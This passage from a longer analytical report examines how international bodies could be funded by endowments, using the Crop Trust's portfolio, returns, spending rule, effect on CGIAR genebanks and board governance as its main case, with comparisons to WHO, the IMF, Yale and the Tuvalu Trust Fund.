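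It is difficult to see who would have paid $50 billion, which is about 125 times the Crop Trust's endowment and slightly more than the portfolio of the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity that Tedros cited as an example. A narrower proposal to replace only the US contribution would have been easier to defend. The United States had contributed almost $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, and WHO could have replaced that income with about $16 billion of capital at 4%. That is still a very large sum, and WHO needed the money within a year.

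In May 2025, WHO's members instead approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed, and raised their assessed contributions by 20%. They left the rest to voluntary donors, as before. A body that has just lost its largest contributor is likely to struggle to raise an endowment, because the remaining donors are already trying to cover the shortfall in its yearly budget.

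### Why donors object

A minister with $100 million for a cause can endow $4 million of work a year or spend it all soon. If people are dying of a treatable disease, the endowment looks hard to justify. The Crop Trust's reviewers unintentionally support spending soon by citing studies that put the economic return on genebanks at 40–60%. If the next dollar spent on genebanks really earned that much, donors would be foolish to leave it in a fund that earns 4% after inflation.

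But those figures describe what genebanks have achieved as a whole, and the next dollar may achieve much less. The international collections need about $20 million a year for routine work, and they can't use $500 million this year to regrow seeds that aren't due until 2050. Inspections can't be done in advance either. The objection is much stronger against WHO's $50 billion, because health ministries could spend much of it on vaccines and clinics right away.

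A government can also spend less by endowing a body than by funding it every year, but the body then bears the investment risk. Suppose a government fully intends to pay $1 million a year forever and can borrow at 2% above inflation. That promise costs it the equivalent of $50 million today ($1 million divided by 0.02). An endowment with a 4% real return needs only $25 million to provide the same income. Because that return is uncertain, a fair donor would give somewhat more than $25 million to compensate the body for the risk.

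Donors also object that they lose control. A government that pays every year can ask for changes every year, and its parliament can see what it got for the money. Tied capital is one compromise. KfW's $21.0 million gift of 2024 sits within the Crop Trust's endowment, but the Trust reports its value separately, and the gift supports only the African genebanks for which Germany intended it. The donor fixes the purpose once and then has no yearly payment to withhold. (Whether states can later freeze or reclaim such gifts is a separate matter, discussed further on.)

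Tied capital with good reporting may satisfy a donor that worries mainly about waste, but it will not satisfy a government that wants to be able to threaten the budget. Founders cannot answer that government's objection without giving up the independence they wanted from the endowment, so some of the largest potential donors are likely to refuse.

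## Investing the capital and the risk of loss

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the capital earns 4% a year after inflation. No safe investment reliably pays that much. Since 1900, shares around the world have returned roughly 5% a year above inflation, and government bonds less than 2%. A fund meant to pay out 3–4% a year forever therefore has to hold a lot of shares, or assets that behave like them, and accept that they will occasionally lose a third or more of their value.

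A rough calculation shows how many shares it needs. Suppose shares earn 5% after inflation, bonds earn 2%, and fees take half a percentage point. If w is the proportion of the fund in shares, then:

Real return = 5% × w + 2% × (1 − w) − 0.5%

An endowment needs about 83% of its capital in shares to return 4%, but only 50% to return 3%. The Crop Trust aims for at least 4% after inflation and fees, measured over rolling ten-year periods. The IMF aims for 3%, so on these assumptions it could keep half its endowment in bonds. Funding the same budget at the lower target takes a third more capital.

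### What the Crop Trust holds

At the end of 2025 the Crop Trust had $401 million in its dollar fund. (The $398 million given earlier leaves out about $3 million that the Trust was about to withdraw.) The portfolio has changed a good deal since the end of 2018, the earliest year in the Crop Trust's *2019 Financial Statement*:

| Type of asset | End of 2018 | End of 2025 | Value at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
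| Shares (equities) | 56% | 52% | $208.6 million |
| Private markets | 2% | 26% | $103.3 million |
| Bonds | 26% | 15% | $61.6 million |
| Hedge funds | 5% | 6% | $23.2 million |
| Commodities and convertible bonds | 4% | none | none |
| Cash | 7% | 1% | $4.5 million |

Private markets are investments that do not trade on an exchange, such as stakes in unlisted companies. Hedge funds are loosely regulated funds that may borrow money or bet on falling prices.

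The Trust has 84% of its dollar fund in shares or similar investments, almost exactly what the rough calculation requires. Shares alone make up 52% of the portfolio, which would be cautious for a 4% target, but private companies and many hedge funds also tend to lose value when shares do. The Trust treats them this way in its own risk estimates. It calculates that a 5% fall in share prices would cost it $16.9 million, which is correct only if private markets and hedge funds also fall by 5%.

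Fees on the dollar fund came to $1.8 million in 2025, about half a percent of its value but nearly a fifth of what the fund paid out for the Trust's work that year.

### Eight years of returns

The Crop Trust reports its annual return in its accounts, usually next to a benchmark of US inflation plus 4%. The series below draws on its 2019 accounts, *2020 Financial Statement*, *2021 Financial Statement*, *2022 Financial Statement*, online report on 2023 and 2025 accounts.

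| Year | Return | US inflation plus 4% | Dollar fund at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −8.2% | 6.0%* | $220 million |
| 2019 | 18.4% | 6.4% | $255 million |
| 2020 | 13.6% | 5.4% | $304 million |
| 2021 | 11.4% | 11.3% | $338 million |
| 2022 | −16.3% | 10.7% | $285 million |
| 2023 | 10.5% | 7.5%* | $308 million |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 7.0%* | $357 million |
| 2025 | 14.3% | 7.1% | $401 million |
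| Compound yearly rate | 5.7% | 7.7% | |

The three benchmarks with an asterisk come from the US consumer price index, and the others come from the Trust. The fund's value reflects gifts and payouts as well as returns. The returns appear to be net of fees, since subtracting fees from each year's gain and dividing by the fund's opening value gives nearly the same figures.

Over the eight years, the fund missed its target by about two percentage points a year. It earned a little over 2% after inflation while the Trust paid out about 3%, so without new gifts the fund would have shrunk in real terms.

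The result depends heavily on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025 the fund earned 7.9% a year, the same as its benchmark. When the preceding bad year is included, the fund falls clearly short of it.

The Trust's own test covers ten years. To pass it for 2016–2025, the fund needed to gain about 30% over 2016 and 2017 combined. World shares gained slightly more than that, but a fund with a substantial amount in bonds would have gained less, so the Trust probably missed the target by a modest margin.

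### The fall of 2022

The fund lost $51 million on its investments in 2022, and its value fell 16%, from $338 million to $285 million. The usual comparison gives a fall of 18%, from $339 million to the $277 million that the Crop Trust reported for the end of 2022. That overstates the fall, because $7.6 million that the Trust was about to withdraw is left out of the $277 million, with no similar deduction from the earlier figure.

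Bonds often hold their value when shares fall, which is the main reason for an endowment to own them. In 2022, however, bonds and shares fell together. Inflation had risen sharply and central banks raised interest rates, which reduced the value of existing bonds with low fixed payments.

A dollar invested in the fund at the end of 2021 would have grown to $1.13 by the end of 2025, before payouts. Prices rose by 16% over those four years, so the $1.13 would have bought about 2% less than the original dollar, even though the fund had three good years in a row after its losses.

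### Errors in the external review

The external review that the Crop Trust commissioned in 2025 gives a much more favorable picture. It reports that the fund returned an average of 5.12% a year for 2019–2024, against 1.07% for the benchmark of US inflation plus 4%. The benchmark figure is impossible, because it would require US prices to have fallen by nearly 3% a year during a period that included the highest inflation in four decades. The benchmark's lowest value in any of those years was 5.4%, and its compound rate was about 8.0%.

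The 5.12% also does not match the accounts, in which the yearly returns compound to 6.8%. The review therefore reports that the fund beat its target by four percentage points a year, when it fell short by more than one.

The reviewers' chart of the fund's value includes the money the Trust had borrowed from KfW in the values for 2018–2020 but leaves it out from 2021 onwards. The chart therefore shows a drop from $366 million in 2020 to $339 million in 2021, although the fund earned 11.4% in 2021 and received $7.6 million in gifts. Excluding the loan, the fund grew from $304 million to $338 million that year.

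The Trust's audited accounts give the correct figures, so there is no reason to suspect an attempt to mislead. But the board and management accepted the review's findings, and a board that believes its fund has beaten the target by four percentage points a year could easily decide it can afford to spend more.

### Has the Trust spent its principal?

According to its 2025 accounts, the Trust pays for its work only from investment income, and "the actual contributions invested in the endowment fund are not drawn on". One can test this by comparing the fund with all the gifts it has received. Subtracting later gifts from the $297 million total, with those for 2023 and 2024 taken from the Crop Trust's *Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2024*, gives the principal at the end of each earlier year:

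| End of year | Gifts received so far | The same gifts after inflation | Fund, less pending withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $214 million | at least $214 million | $216 million |
| 2021 | $245 million | $270 million | $333 million |
| 2022 | $253 million | $296 million | $277 million |
| 2023 | $259 million | $312 million | $306 million |
| 2024 | $297 million | $358 million | $357 million |
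| 2025 | $297 million | $368 million | $398 million |

In nominal terms, the claim holds in all these years, but only narrowly in 2018, when a further fall of 1 or 2% would have taken the fund below its principal. It may not hold for 2015. The reviewers' figures imply that donors had given about $160 million by the end of 2014, and the fund stood at $157 million a year later. Rounding or the timing of gifts could explain this small gap.

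The claim also depends on how investment income is defined in the accounts. The Trust withdrew $11.0 million in 2022, when it had no overall investment income. The money came from gains the fund had built up in earlier years. This is a reasonable way to run an endowment, but it means that "investment income" covers whatever the fund holds above the original gifts.

The claim does not hold after adjusting for inflation. At the end of 2022, the fund had $277 million but would have needed $296 million to match the purchasing power of its gifts. It was still short a year later, and the Trust kept withdrawing money throughout.

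Even these figures overstate the fund's performance, because the third column adjusts gifts made before the end of 2018 only for inflation since then. More than half of the money arrived before 2015. If those older gifts came on average between 2010 and 2012, donors' contributions were worth roughly $390–400 million in 2025 prices, about the same as the fund. So after two decades the Trust has roughly preserved the value of what donors gave and paid for some useful work, but it has built up no real cushion.

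### The chance of a real loss over 20 years

The past record is one draw from many possible ones. A simple formula estimates how often a fund would end up with less purchasing power than it started with. Let m be the fund's compound real return after fees, s the proportion it pays out each year, n the number of years, and σ the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly returns. Then, approximately:

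Chance of a real loss = Φ((s − m) × √n / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point. The fund grows by m − s in a typical year, which adds up to n × (m − s) over n years. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the effect of luck grows more slowly, as σ × √n.

The Crop Trust's eight annual returns have a standard deviation of about 12%, which implies a standard deviation of about 54% over 20 years (12% × √20). If the fund earns 5% a year and pays out 4%, it would grow by only 20% over that period without random variation in returns. That variation can easily outweigh the growth, and the chance of a real loss after 20 years is 35%.

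For a fund that pays out 4% of its value every year for 20 years, with 12% volatility, the formula gives:

| Compound real return | Chance of any real loss | Chance of losing a quarter or more | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65% | 44% | 18% |
| 4% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 35% | 18% | 5% |

The Trust's target corresponds to the middle row. A fund that has an expected return of 4% and spends 4% has a 50% chance of losing real value and a 10% chance of losing half. Cutting the payout to 3% lowers the chance of any loss to 35%. The Trust has stayed below its 4% limit, withdrawing 3.06% of the fund's three-year average value in 2024 and 3.31% in 2025.

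Founders should also check whether an adviser is quoting a simple or a compound average return. A fund that loses 20% one year and gains 20% the next has a simple average return of zero, but it has lost 4% of its money. With 12% volatility, a simple average of 4% compounds to only about 3.3%, and the chance of a real loss over 20 years rises to about 61%.

The formula assumes that one year's return doesn't help predict the next and that returns follow a bell curve. Real markets crash more often than a bell curve predicts, which makes the estimates too optimistic. But shares tend somewhat to recover after large falls, which would make 20-year losses rarer than the table shows.

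The bigger problem is that nobody knows m. With 12% volatility, an eight-year average return has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The Trust's real return of just over 2% is therefore consistent with a long-run return of either zero or 6%. Even a working lifetime of data could not show whether a founding conference should assume 4% or 4.5%.

### A bad first decade

Suppose two funds start with $100 million and each withdraws $4 million a year in constant prices. Over 20 years, both earn a compound return of 4% a year after inflation. The first earns nothing after inflation for ten years and then 8.2% a year for the next ten. The second earns the same returns in reverse order.

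The first fund ends with $73 million in today's money and the second with $121 million. The first had to sell assets to pay its bills in the bad decade, so it had much less money invested during the good one.

A fund that pays out 4% of its current value, instead of a fixed sum, ends at about $100 million whichever order the returns come in. But the budget then takes the loss when returns are poor. After a decade with no real return, the payout would be a third lower than at the start.

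US shares lost nearly 30% of their real value between the end of 1999 and the end of 2009, even with dividends reinvested. A newly founded body is more exposed to such a loss than an old one because it has no accumulated gains to fall back on, as the Crop Trust's narrow escape in 2018 shows. Founders could reduce the danger by investing the capital in stages over several years, or by asking donors to cover part of the budget while the fund builds a margin.

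### Currencies

The Trust counts its money in dollars, pays its staff in Bonn in euros and supports genebanks whose costs are in many other currencies. It estimates that a 10% rise in the dollar would reduce its net assets by $17.8 million, because many of its investments are in other currencies and would be worth less in dollars. It considers insuring against all currency movements too expensive.

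How much exchange rates matter depends on where a body spends its money. During 2025 the dollar fell by about 12% against the euro, so the fund's 14.3% return, its best since 2019, was only about 1% in euros. An inspectorate based in Vienna or Geneva would pay most of its salaries in euros or Swiss francs, and could have to cut staff even after a year of excellent dollar returns. Holding most of its bonds in the currency of its payroll would reduce this risk.

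### Assets that are hard to sell

About 30% of the dollar fund, or $121 million, is in private markets and hedge funds that the Trust cannot value from market prices. The Trust uses the values that the underlying funds' managers report, without adjusting them. Such values tend to lag behind the stock market, so the dollar fund's true volatility is probably higher than 12%.

Judging by the gains in the Trust's accounts, its private holdings earned about 7% in 2025 and between 4% and 5% in 2024, less than the fund as a whole in both years. The usual argument for private markets is that investors earn more in return for locking up their money. The Trust's private holdings did far better in 2021, when it held much less of them. Private investments take years to pay off, so it is too early to call the Trust's move into them a mistake.

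The Trust aims to be able to turn 75% of the endowment into cash within three months and 5% within a week, in normal market conditions. It met both targets at the end of 2025. It probably met the first only narrowly, because private markets alone made up just over a quarter of the dollar fund.

Being unable to sell private assets quickly is a minor risk for a body that only needs its yearly payout, because the remaining $280 million would cover the 2025 payout 28 times over. The risk is greater in a crash. If listed shares fell by 40% while reported private values stayed the same, private markets would rise from 26% to 33% of the fund, and the Trust would have to pay the genebanks by selling bonds or cheap shares. A body that might need to move its capital out of a hostile country at short notice has a much stronger reason to avoid private assets.

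### The low-risk alternative

Inflation-linked government bonds remove much of this uncertainty. The issuing government raises the bond's value in line with consumer prices, so an investor who holds it to maturity knows the real return in advance. Long-term US bonds of this kind yielded roughly 2.5% above inflation in late 2025.

The extra safety requires more capital. To provide $100 million a year in constant prices, an endowment needs $4 billion if it pays out 2.5% a year, compared with $2.5 billion if it pays out 4%. For the Crop Trust's $34 million a year, the capital needed would rise from $850 million to $1.36 billion.

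Founders cannot lock in a yield forever. The longest US inflation-linked bonds mature after 30 years, and the body would have to reinvest at the rate available at that point. At the end of 2021 these bonds yielded less than zero after inflation, so no amount of capital invested in them could have funded a permanent budget. Their prices also move sharply before maturity. Long inflation-linked bonds lost roughly 30% of their market value in 2022, although investors who hold them to maturity will still receive every promised payment.

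These bonds are much better suited to a fixed term. At a 2.5% yield, founders could secure $100 million a year for 30 years, adjusted for US inflation, with about $2.09 billion. That is less than the $2.5 billion they would need for a perpetual endowment at 4%, and the payments would not depend on the stock market.

If founders raised $2.5 billion, they could put $2.09 billion into such bonds and the remaining $410 million or so into shares. At a real return of 5% after fees, the shares would grow to about $1.8 billion over 30 years, enough to pay out about $70 million a year thereafter at 4%. The body would probably end up with a smaller permanent budget than under an ordinary endowment, but a crash could not reduce its funding in the first 30 years. This seems a good trade for an inspectorate that has to survive early conflicts with powerful states.

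The one serious drawback of inflation-linked government bonds is that the body would depend on a single government to honour them, and only a few governments sell them in large amounts. If the United States issued the bonds and was also one of the states under inspection, the body would have replaced the risk of a market crash with a political risk.

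## How returns become a yearly budget

An organisation pays its staff every month, but its investments earn money unevenly. Under the simplest spending rule, an endowment pays out a fixed percentage of the fund's current value, so a 30% fall in the fund means a 30% cut in the next budget. Most endowments therefore smooth their payouts, which makes budgets steadier, but they then keep spending at the old level for a while after the fund has lost value.

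### The Crop Trust's ceiling

The Crop Trust's 4% of average value is a maximum. If V₁ to V₁₂ are the dollar fund's values in the twelve quarters up to 31 December before the budget year, then:

Ceiling = 4% × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁₂) / 12

The board then approves an amount at or below the ceiling, and the staff withdraw what they need up to that amount. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from the Crop Trust's 2025 accounts, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from its financial statements for those years.

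| Year | Twelve-quarter average | Ceiling (4%) | Board approved | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $275 million | $11.0 million | 4% | $11.0 million (4%) |
| 2023 | $288 million | $11.5 million | 2.86% | $7.7 million (2.69%) |
| 2024 | $300 million | $12.0 million | 3.5% | $9.2 million (3.06%) |
| 2025 | $303 million | $12.1 million | 3.7% | $10.0 million (3.31%) |

(The averages and ceilings are calculated from the sums withdrawn and the percentages.)

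The fund lost 16% in 2022, but the ceiling for 2023 rose because the average used to set it no longer included the quarters of 2019, when the fund was much smaller. The quarters of 2022 replaced them, and their values were higher even after the fall. A board that followed the formula mechanically would have spent more in 2023 than the year before. The Trust's board instead approved its lowest percentage of the four years.

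The same lag makes payouts look larger than they are when a fund is growing. The 3.31% withdrawal in 2025 was 2.8% of the fund's value at the start of that year.

### A 30% fall, worked through

Suppose a body has had a steady $1 billion for three years and pays out the full 4% under the Trust's formula, or $40 million. In the first quarter of the year the fund drops by 30% to $700 million and stays there. That year's budget is already set, so the payout is still $40 million. At the end of the year the average covers eight quarters at the old value and four at the new one:

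4% × (8 × $1,000 million + 4 × $700 million) / 12 = $36 million

A year later, the average covers four quarters at the old value and eight at the new one, so the payout is $32 million. The year after that, all twelve quarters are at $700 million and the payout is $28 million, so averaging has delayed the full 30% cut but not prevented it.

The delay is still useful because it gives a body three years to look for other money and to reduce staff by leaving posts unfilled instead of dismissing people. If the fund returns to $1 billion after four quarters, the payout falls no lower than $36 million, but it stays there for three years because the bad quarters take that long to leave the average.

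But the delay means that the body takes out $24 million more than 4% of the fund's reduced value in the three years before the payout reaches $28 million. The example is based on returns high enough to cover this and keep the fund at $700 million. With a real return of only 4%, the fund would fall to about $675 million, and the payout would settle at $27 million a year in today's money instead of $28 million.

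A falling payout is harder to manage if the body has promised the money to someone. The Crop Trust supports genebanks through long-term grants, which cover part of a genebank's essential operations, and long-term partnership agreements, which cover all of them and have no end date. Under a 2018 agreement, it guarantees the International Rice Research Institute $1.4 million a year. In the example, a body that had committed $28 million of its $40 million to such agreements could keep its promises after the fall, but would have nothing left for anything else. Paying an inspectorate's permanent staff would be a similar commitment.

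### Fairness between generations

The classic account of what an endowed body may spend is *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), by the Yale economist James Tobin. He called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He assumed that the institution would last forever and that its trustees should care as much about its work in a hundred years as about its work today. On these assumptions, they may spend only what the fund can sustain indefinitely, which in the simplest case is its real return.

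Tobin also held that trustees should not spend in anticipation of future gifts, and should expand the activities an endowment supports only once the new capital has arrived. This rule is hard to follow for a body like the Trust, which is always raising money and whose grantees want to know what it will pay in three years' time.

One objection is that future generations will probably be richer. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) that if tomorrow's students will be better off than today's, saving for their benefit is an odd kind of fairness. This matters less for seeds, because a collection that dies this decade is no use to later generations, however rich they are. The objection has more force for a body whose hardest work comes early. If an inspectorate's first twenty years matter most, its founders may be right to let it spend more than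 the sustainable amount in those years, as long as they decide this openly and not by assuming a high return.

Tobin's principle sets the long-run level of spending but not how quickly the payout should respond to a loss. Smoothing favours whoever is there when the loss occurs. In the example above, the people who worked for the body in the first three years got $24 million that their successors will go without.

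### Smoothing more heavily

Yale's own rule, which other universities have copied, starts from last year's payout instead of an average of past values. In simplified form:

This year's payout = 80% × last year's payout, raised for inflation + 20% × target rate × value of the fund

Each year the payout closes a fifth of the gap between what the body has been spending and what the fund can now support. The table applies three rules to the same 30% fall, with a 4% target, no inflation and a fund that stays at $700 million:

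| | 4% of current value | Twelve-quarter average | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the fall | $40.0 million | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
| 1 year later | $28.0 million | $36.0 million | $37.6 million |
| 2 years later | $28.0 million | $32.0 million | $35.7 million |
| 3 years later | $28.0 million | $28.0 million | $34.1 million |
| 5 years later | $28.0 million | $28.0 million | $31.9 million |
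| 10 years later | $28.0 million | $28.0 million | $29.3 million |

The mix is much easier to manage because it never cuts the budget by more than about 6% in a year, but it also keeps the payout too high for a decade.

In *How to Squander Your Endowment*, Philip Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin explain how a smoothed spending rule can drain a fund. A body that withdraws 4% of its fund's current value each year can never spend it all, because each withdrawal leaves 96%. Under a smoothed rule, the payout depends partly on the fund's past value, so after a large enough loss the body withdraws more each year than the fund can earn. As the fund shrinks, the same payout takes a larger share of it, so it shrinks faster.

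With the 80/20 mix and investments that earn nothing, the fund will eventually run out if the payout exceeds about 16% of its value, because the fund then shrinks faster than the payout. A payout that starts at 4% would pass that level only if the fund lost about three-quarters of its value and then failed to recover. US shares did lose more than that between 1929 and 1932, but a diversified fund probably would not. The twelve-quarter average is safer because it drops old values after three years, so only a loss of more than nine-tenths would exhaust the fund.

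So a body that starts with a 4% payout is very unlikely to exhaust its fund. The risk is higher for one that starts at 6% and keeps up its spending in bad years by counting on good years to come. Yale also keeps its payout within a band around the fund's market value. A founding agreement could easily reduce the risk by capping the payout at, for example, 6% of the fund's current value, whatever the smoothing formula gives. In the worked example this cap would not have changed the payout, because $40 million is 5.7% of $700 million.

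### A separate buffer

The Tuvalu Trust Fund smooths its payouts with a second account. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, set up the fund in 1987 by an agreement with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to support the government's budget. The capital sits in the A Account. The fund's managers compare this account with its maintained value, which is the contributions adjusted for Australian inflation. They move any surplus above that value to a B Account, which the government draws on as needed.

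Tuvalu's rule protects the capital much more strongly than the Crop Trust's does. The Crop Trust kept withdrawing money while its fund was below the inflation-adjusted value of its gifts, which Tuvalu's rule would not have allowed. But when withdrawals stop, Tuvalu's budget depends entirely on its buffer, the B Account. After the 2008 financial crisis, the A Account made no distributions for several years, and Tuvalu had to draw down the B Account.

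After a 30% fall, the $1 billion body's capital account couldn't pay anything until it had grown from $700 million back to $1 billion in today's money. At a real return of 4% and with no withdrawals, that takes nine years, so the buffer would have to cover nine years' payouts. A buffer of $160 million, or four years' payouts, would run out less than halfway through. Markets sometimes recover much faster than this, but a founder can't count on it.

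The Tuvalu design is probably best for a government, which has taxes and can get by on less from its fund for a few years. An inspectorate with no other income would be safer with a rule that always pays something. It could still copy part of the Tuvalu design by keeping two years' payouts in short-term bonds, to avoid having to sell shares right after a crash.

### The IMF's yearly decision

The IMF's investment rules set a return target for the endowment, but they do not specify what percentage to spend or when payouts should begin. Because the IMF decides what to do with the income each financial year, it has no obligation to pay anything out. Withdrawing capital is harder because reducing the amount invested requires 70% of the total votes.

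A body that lived off its endowment would need to settle in advance how much of its returns to spend each year. Otherwise its staff would wait for that decision every year, as other organisations wait for their largest donor. An organisation that earns most of its income by lending can leave the question open.

Anyone writing a spending rule could usefully copy how the IMF measures its endowment's real return. It uses the price index from its own administrative budget, adjusted to use actual US inflation instead of a forecast. This tests whether the endowment keeps up with the IMF's own costs rather than with the prices a typical American household pays. An inspectorate that mostly employs engineers in Europe would need such an index even more.

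### What boards do after a loss

Boards don't always follow their own payout formulas. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues studied US research universities from the mid-1980s to 2009 in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014). They compared each university's payout with the one its stated rule implied, then looked at how the difference changed after investment gains and losses that were large relative to the university's budget.

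After losses, universities cut endowment payouts below what their rules implied, but after gains they did not raise them above it. The researchers call this hoarding. Universities that treated their endowments as insurance would have paid out more than the rule allowed in bad times, and those that cared only about steady budgets would have stuck to the rule. Hoarding was strongest where the endowment was close to its value when the current president took office, which suggests that presidents did not want to be remembered for leaving the fund smaller than they had found it.

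The Crop Trust behaved similarly to the universities, although they are not international bodies and most have tuition fees and research grants to fall back on. At the end of 2022, its fund was worth only about 9% more than the total its donors had given, which it promises not to spend. For 2023, it could have withdrawn $11.5 million but took $7.7 million.

In October 2022, when the losses were already plain, the board approved the full 4%. But the Trust spent only $7.3 million of the $11.0 million on its work, 17% less than it had taken from the fund for this purpose in 2021, and put the other $3.7 million into its unrestricted reserves. The Crop Trust's *Minutes of the 26th Meeting of the Donors' Council* (2022) record that the United States asked about this transfer two days before the board approved it. The executive director, Stefan Schmitz, replied that reserves of $5–8 million were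 good practice for an organisation of the Trust's size, but the Trust held $12.0 million in reserves at the end of the year.

The timing was unlucky, because the $3.7 million would have grown to about $5.0 million by the end of 2025 if it had stayed in the fund. The Trust was in effect building a small B Account, but it did so by selling after a fall, and a buffer should be filled after a good year.

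### What the genebanks lost

The Trust pays for only around a quarter of the essential operations of the CGIAR genebanks. Most of the rest comes from CGIAR's pooled funds, to which donors contribute for the whole partnership. CGIAR (2022) planned three years of funding like this:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential operations, total cost | $16.1 million | $16.1 million | $16.1 million |
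| Paid by the Crop Trust | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $6.5 million |
| Paid from pooled funds | $11.5 million | $11.5 million | $9.6 million |
| Plant health, policy and management, also from pooled funds | $6.3 million | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Total request to pooled funds | $17.8 million | $17.8 million | $15.9 million |

A year later, CGIAR (2023) reported that the Trust had lowered its expected contribution for the three years from $21.5 million to $14 million. The request to the pooled funds therefore rose from $15.9 million to $17.7 million.

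The Trust's payments in the 2022 plan add up to $15.7 million, not $21.5 million, and a $7.5 million cut would have left a gap much larger than $1.8 million. A cut from $15.7 million to $14 million fits that gap far better. The $21.5 million was probably an earlier commitment that the Trust had already reduced by the time CGIAR drew up the 2022 plan.

If so, the Trust's contribution stayed at roughly $4.7 million in 2024. That is a milder outcome than the headline figures suggest, but CGIAR had already counted on an increase of $1.9 million.

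CGIAR gives no reason for the revision, but the spending rule did not force it. The Trust's ceilings for 2022–2024 add up to $34.5 million, enough to cover the original $21.5 million and its overheads. The Trust spent about $24 million of that on all its work.

The nearest thing to an explanation comes from the Donors' Council meeting of October 2022, a year before CGIAR reported the revision. Schmitz told donors that the Trust would take on new long-term commitments more slowly than demand would justify. He attributed this to turbulent markets and a difficult few years for fundraising, partly because of COVID. The following spring, the board agreed to invite more genebanks to apply for full-cost agreements. According to the Crop Trust's *Executive Board Meeting (EB/2023/1) Summary Report* (2023), the finance committee wanted the genebanks to understand that an agreement would depend on available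 money as well as their performance.

Overheads also put pressure on the endowment, which paid $0.8 million for the Trust's communications, donor relations and management in 2021 and $2.0 million in each of 2022 and 2023. Yearly grants had previously eased the demands on the fund. Germany and the European Commission gave $5 million to supplement the payout in 2021, but in 2022 the Commission gave $1 million, and its annual grant then ended. At the donors' meeting in November 2023, several donors questioned using endowment money for overheads.

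The market fall probably contributed by making the board more cautious, but weak fundraising and higher overheads seem to have mattered too. A model that applied 4% to an average would not reflect any of these three factors.

The Trust did not use its reserves to fill the gap either. At the 2022 meeting, its finance director had told the European Union that the reserves were meant to help protect genebanks from reduced funding. The Trust had $11.9 million in reserve at the end of 2023, more than six times the extra money that CGIAR had to find for 2024. Over the next two years, it drew about $1.2 million from the reserve for its fundraising initiative and nothing to replace the cancelled increase. That may be defensible, since a cancelled increase is not an emergency, but a reserve helps grantees only if its rules specify when they can expect to benefit from it.

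Inflation also reduced what the support could buy. When the European Commission asked in October 2022 whether the Trust's projections allowed for inflation, Schmitz said they assumed 2% a year. US prices were then rising at nearly 8%.

The genebanks withstood the funding shock because CGIAR pays their core budget in full whatever happens to the rest of its funding, as it has for more than a decade. CGIAR credits this security with helping one of its centres rebuild its wheat, barley and legume collections after leaving Syria. Most of that stability came from yearly donors agreeing to fund the genebanks first, rather than from an endowment. Others had to absorb the shortfall, and in the Crop Trust's *Minutes of the 28th Meeting of the Donors' Council* (2023), CGIAR's head of fundraising, André Zandstra, warns that filling the gap strains money for research.

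Zandstra asked the Trust to state a baseline for 2025–2027, and Schmitz agreed to give one as a guaranteed minimum that would rise as the endowment grew. A guaranteed minimum is a better promise than a forecast, and founders could write one into a spending rule from the start. A body that commits no more than 70% of its normal payout in advance can still meet that commitment if the endowment falls by 30%, and its board can decide on the rest each year once it knows what the fund is worth.

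## Who controls the money

Five groups usually share control of an endowment. A governing board decides how much risk to take and how much to spend, and a committee of the board monitors the investments between meetings. An outside investment manager buys and sells, a custodian holds the assets, and auditors check the accounts. Splitting the work makes theft difficult, because the manager who orders a trade does not hold the assets, but it also means the board depends on the others for its information.

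At the Crop Trust, the main roles look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who chooses them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the investment policy and payout | Executive Board | The Plant Treaty's governing body, the donors and the Board itself | Members know little about investing or favour a government |
| Monitor the investments | Investment Committee | Executive Board | Members rely on the manager's own reports |
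| Choose the investments | Mercer, a consulting and investment firm | The Trust, after a tender | Fees are high, or the manager takes too much risk |
| Check the accounts | PwC | Executive Board | The accounts are accurate but the investments are bad |

The Trust's accounts mention a custodian without naming it. The custodian matters most if a government tries to freeze the assets, which the next section covers.

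### How the Crop Trust chooses its board

Under the Crop Trust's *Constitution of the Global Crop Diversity Trust* (2014), the Board has up to 13 members, 11 of whom can vote:

- The governing body of the Plant Treaty, which represents the treaty's member states, appoints four.
- The Donors' Council appoints four.
- The Board can appoint two more, to improve its balance or add skills such as financial management.
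- The Trust's executive director has a vote.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the chair of CGIAR each appoint one non-voting member of the Board. CGIAR's genebanks receive most of the long-term grants, so it makes sense for CGIAR to advise the Board but not vote on its own funding.

The members appointed by the treaty states and by the donors serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to take instructions from a government. Each group has four of the 11 votes, two short of a majority, so neither can control the Board alone. Members can still favour whoever appointed them, especially if they hope for a second term.

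Large donors have little formal power. The Crop Trust's *Rules of Procedure for the Donor’s Council* give each member one vote and require two-thirds of the votes cast for a contested decision. Germany and the United States have given 55% of the endowment's capital but have only two votes between them.

The Board must consult the Donors' Council before it adopts an investment policy, but it needs the Council's consent only for major borrowing. The Board also decides how much a donor must give to join the Council. This is a little circular, because the Council appoints four of the Board's members.

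Many donors hardly use their powers. The Crop Trust's external reviewers counted 37 eligible members, of whom about 23 came to a typical meeting between 2018 and 2024. Only eight came in October 2018. The reviewers described some members as "dormant". When the Council had two Board seats to fill in 2011, it had only two candidates, according to the published minutes (Crop Trust 2011).

Low attendance makes the Council easier to capture. A third of the active members is a quorum, so if 30 were active, ten could hold a meeting and seven of those could choose a Board member. Nobody has much reason to do this at a seed charity, but a government under inspection might try it.

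### Mercer's several roles

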